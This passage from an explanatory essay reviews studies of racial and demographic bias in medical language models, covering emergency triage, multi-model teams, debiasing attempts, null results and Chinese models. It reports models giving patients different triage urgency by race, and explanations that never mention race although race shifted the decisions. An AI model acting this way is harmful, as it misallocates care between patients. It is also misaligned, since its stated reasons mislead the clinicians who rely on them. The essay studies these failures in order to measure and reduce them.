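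In the researchers' own results, White men came last, or tied for last, in three of the seven models, although the researchers write that White men were the least favoured group in every model. GPT-4o gave the lowest priority to American Indian patients of both sexes, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it to Black men, although Gemini's differences were small enough to be due to chance.

### Teams of models and attempts to fix them

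Hospitals may eventually use several models together, with each one reviewing the others' advice. Wang, Wang and Yang tested whether this reduces bias. They built teams from five copies of one model, let the copies exchange opinions for two rounds, and then combined their answers in a final step. They tried one arrangement in which every copy could read all the others' opinions, and three in which the copies were connected in a ring, a chain, or a hub with spokes.

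All 20 combinations of model and arrangement gave the Black versions more urgent care on average. The final gaps ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 of a triage level. A gap of 0.05 is like moving one Black patient in twenty up one level.

One would expect this from the experiment on programmers by Cowgill and colleagues, since averaging removes only errors that differ. In one case, three copies gave the Black version a more urgent level and two gave both versions the same level. After a round of discussion, all five gave the Black version a more urgent level. A team of five different models was the most accurate team, and its gap was only 0.017, but the gap was still in the same direction.

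The researchers then tried to remove the gap:

- *An instruction to be fair.* They told the final step to ignore race. The gap changed by no more than about 0.02 in any team, sometimes in the wrong direction.
- *Hiding race at the final step.* This also changed very little, because the copies had already put the difference into the triage levels they passed on.
- *A warning to every copy.* They told each copy that language models can rely on stereotypes, and asked it to treat all groups the same. The gap grew in 17 of the 20 teams.
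- *Showing the copies different patients.* One copy read the Black version, another the White, and the others the Hispanic, Asian and race-free versions. When every copy could read all the others, the gap shrank by 67–94%. In the chain it grew in three of the five models.

The last result is less impressive than it sounds. The final step in these mixed teams used only the race-free case and produced a single decision, so there were no separate decisions for the Black and White versions to compare. The researchers instead measured how much the answers of the copy that had read the Black version and the copy that had read the White version differed after their discussion. Copies that can read one another's answers tend to agree, so some narrowing was likely.

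The researchers also tried a simpler solution, giving every copy the race-free case from the start. This removed the gap by design and did not reduce accuracy, so hiding race failed only when they did it too late. They argue that mixed teams could still be useful where the rest of a record reveals a patient's race. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem. In one set of runs, the researchers asked the models to explain each decision. The Black and White versions received different triage levels in 62 of 720 comparisons, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

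### Tests that found little or nothing

Not every audit finds bias. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports no significant racial differences in how accurately GPT-5 made diagnoses from text, three in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers made 108 comparisons across the three models, and chance alone would produce about five significant results at the usual 5% level, so these four are weak evidence of real differences.

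Lee and colleagues found no significant differences by race or sex in Gemini 2.0 Flash or in o3-mini, a model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering. Asking other models to work through a case step by step reduced the differences. In GPT-4o-mini, the difference between Native Hawaiian women and White men fell from 0.66 of a level to 0.23. Other researchers had earlier tested GPT-3.5 on texts about HIV patients and also found no significant racial bias.

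These results may conflict less with the others than they seem to. A radiology question has a correct answer, and a patient's race rarely changes it. Triage requires judging how cautious to be, so an irrelevant detail can more easily change the decision. That would explain why the emergency audit found equal accuracy but unequal urgency. It doesn't explain the results for o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did the same triage task as the other models.

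It is hard to tell how common bias is from the number of published studies that report it, because researchers may be less likely to write up a test that found nothing, and journals less likely to publish it. A very large test can also detect differences too small to matter. Both problems could affect *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review that calls such biases "pervasive". A hospital can learn more from the size of the effect in the model it plans to use than from the share of studies that found one.

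### Does bias follow the society that built the model?

If models absorb the assumptions of the people who build them, Chinese and American models should have different biases. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, on 19 cases, varying the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance.

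The models recommended sending uninsured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones. The difference was 1.1 points between ethnic minorities and the Han majority, and 0.8 points between patients with low and high incomes. Liu and colleagues interpret these referrals as possible refusals to treat. They link this to China's health system, in which hospitals take a financial risk by treating patients who may not be able to pay. Unlike the models in the *Nature Medicine* audit, the Chinese ones did not recommend scans more often for richer patients.

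This fits the idea that a model learns the practices of a particular health system. But the insurance result came mostly from Qwen, even though companies in the same country built all three models. The models differed even more when the researchers asked them to invent patients for teaching medical students. For high blood pressure, 20% of Qwen's patients belonged to an ethnic minority, about twice the real share, while Baichuan included none. Ernie made 79% of its patients men, compared with 42% in reality.

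The experiment also can't separate the influence of a model's builders from that of the text it learned from. To do that, researchers would have to give American models the same Chinese cases. If those models also sent uninsured patients elsewhere, the cases or the Chinese text that all the models had learned from would explain this better than the builders' influence.

Wang, Liu and colleagues compared models from both countries, but only in English. Their detailed results don't show the split described in their summary, in which Western models picked rural children as more at risk of obesity and Chinese models picked urban children. Among the Chinese models, DeepSeek picked the urban child on four of six topics, Qwen picked the rural child on all six, as Claude did, and GLM gave mixed answers.

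Other biases appear in models from different countries. In the triage experiment, Qwen3 was biased in the same direction as models from American companies and the French company Mistral. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* examined 36,000 invented patients with 18 medical conditions. OpenAI's o3-mini and China's DeepSeek-R1 both wrote about Black patients far more often than American disease statistics would justify. Where a model was built therefore seems a poor guide to how it will treat race in an American case. Companies in different countries train their models on much of the same English text and may copy one another's methods.

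### Why would a model give Black patients more urgent care?

The audits of triage mostly found that models overestimated Black patients' needs, and researchers have not settled why. A model that copied the decisions of American hospitals should, if anything, underestimate those needs, as the patient-risk score did.

The models may have learned a stereotype of Black patients as sicker. Medical writing often reports that Black Americans have higher rates of some diseases and die of them more often. A model that applies such averages to every Black patient would rate the same symptoms as more dangerous in a Black patient than in a White one. The systematic review describes a test in which GPT-3.5 predicted death for up to 62% of Black patients and 57% of White ones. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment in which GPT-4, asked to describe a case of the lung disease sarcoidosis, made the patient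 Black 97% of the time.

But a model can have such an association without it affecting its decisions. o3-mini, which generated too many Black patients, showed no significant bias in triage. The stereotype also doesn't explain why the models in 18 of the 20 teams in the team experiment gave Asian patients, too, slightly more urgent care than White patients.

Another possibility is overcorrection. Developers use human ratings and written principles to train models to avoid discrimination, and a model might learn to favour groups that people often discriminate against. Lee and colleagues suspect something like this. The best evidence may be that the models favoured Black patients more after being warned that racial disparities in care are harmful. A model that was only following a stereotype about illness should have favoured them less, if it could follow the instruction at all.

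But the warning also named race, and drawing attention to race could strengthen any association a model has with it. Overcorrection also does not easily explain the low priority that GPT-4o gave American Indian patients. A better test would be to give a model the same cases before and after its further training, as Neuman proposed for questions of justice.

The models may also be partly right. A pulse oximeter tends to read too high on dark skin, so a reading of 93% is more worrying in a Black patient than in a White one. Black patients may also have more undiagnosed illness. Two identical records can therefore describe people with different risks, and a careful doctor might reasonably see the Black patient sooner.

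This could justify some of the shift, but probably not all of it, because it would apply to patients with breathing trouble and borderline readings but hardly to someone with a sprained ankle. None of the explanations in the team experiment mentioned race, so there is no sign that the models reasoned this way. Checking the answers against recorded triage levels can't show whether the shift was justified, because nurses assigned those levels and may have been biased themselves. Researchers would need to see which patients later got worse.

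These explanations can all be true of different models, or of one model with different patients. Current evidence slightly favors overcorrection as the explanation for the triage results, while stereotypes better explain the invented patients.

Wang, Wang and Yang argue that the shift is a harm because care should depend on what a patient needs. An emergency department has a limited number of doctors, so when a label moves one person forward, somebody else waits longer. The person who moves forward may also get unnecessary tests or a hospital stay, which carry risks. Some people might still welcome the shift as compensation for past neglect, but it would be poorly targeted, because it would help a Black patient with excellent care at home as much as one who has not seen a doctor for ten years.

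### What a written case leaves out

A swap test starts with a finished record, but much of the inequality in medicine happens earlier, when clinicians decide whether to believe a patient's account of pain, which tests to order and what to write down. The test deliberately holds these decisions fixed. It can show that a model's output changes with the word "Black", but a model whose output doesn't change can still lead to worse care for Black patients if it relies on records that understate their needs, as the patient-risk score did.

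Adding a patient's race to a test case can also exaggerate a bias. "A 47-year-old Black male" puts race in the opening words of a short case, whereas a real hospital file may mention it once among pages of notes, or not at all. But the test also leaves out other ways that real patients reveal their background. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that language models are biased against speakers of African American English. A patient who describes chest pain to a chatbot in that dialect might get different advice without mentioning race.

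These audits also don't measure what doctors and nurses do with the advice. A nurse who can see the patient may overrule a triage level that looks wrong, or may accept it because the department is busy. Nurses may have biases too, which researchers could measure by giving them the same altered cases. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether a shift in one case out of twenty is better or worse than current practice.

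Omar's team plans to simulate longer consultations and then try models in hospitals. A hospital that already used a model for triage could learn a lot by randomizing whether the text the model reads includes the patient's race, and then comparing how long patients in each group wait, how often nurses overrule the model, and how many patients get worse while waiting.
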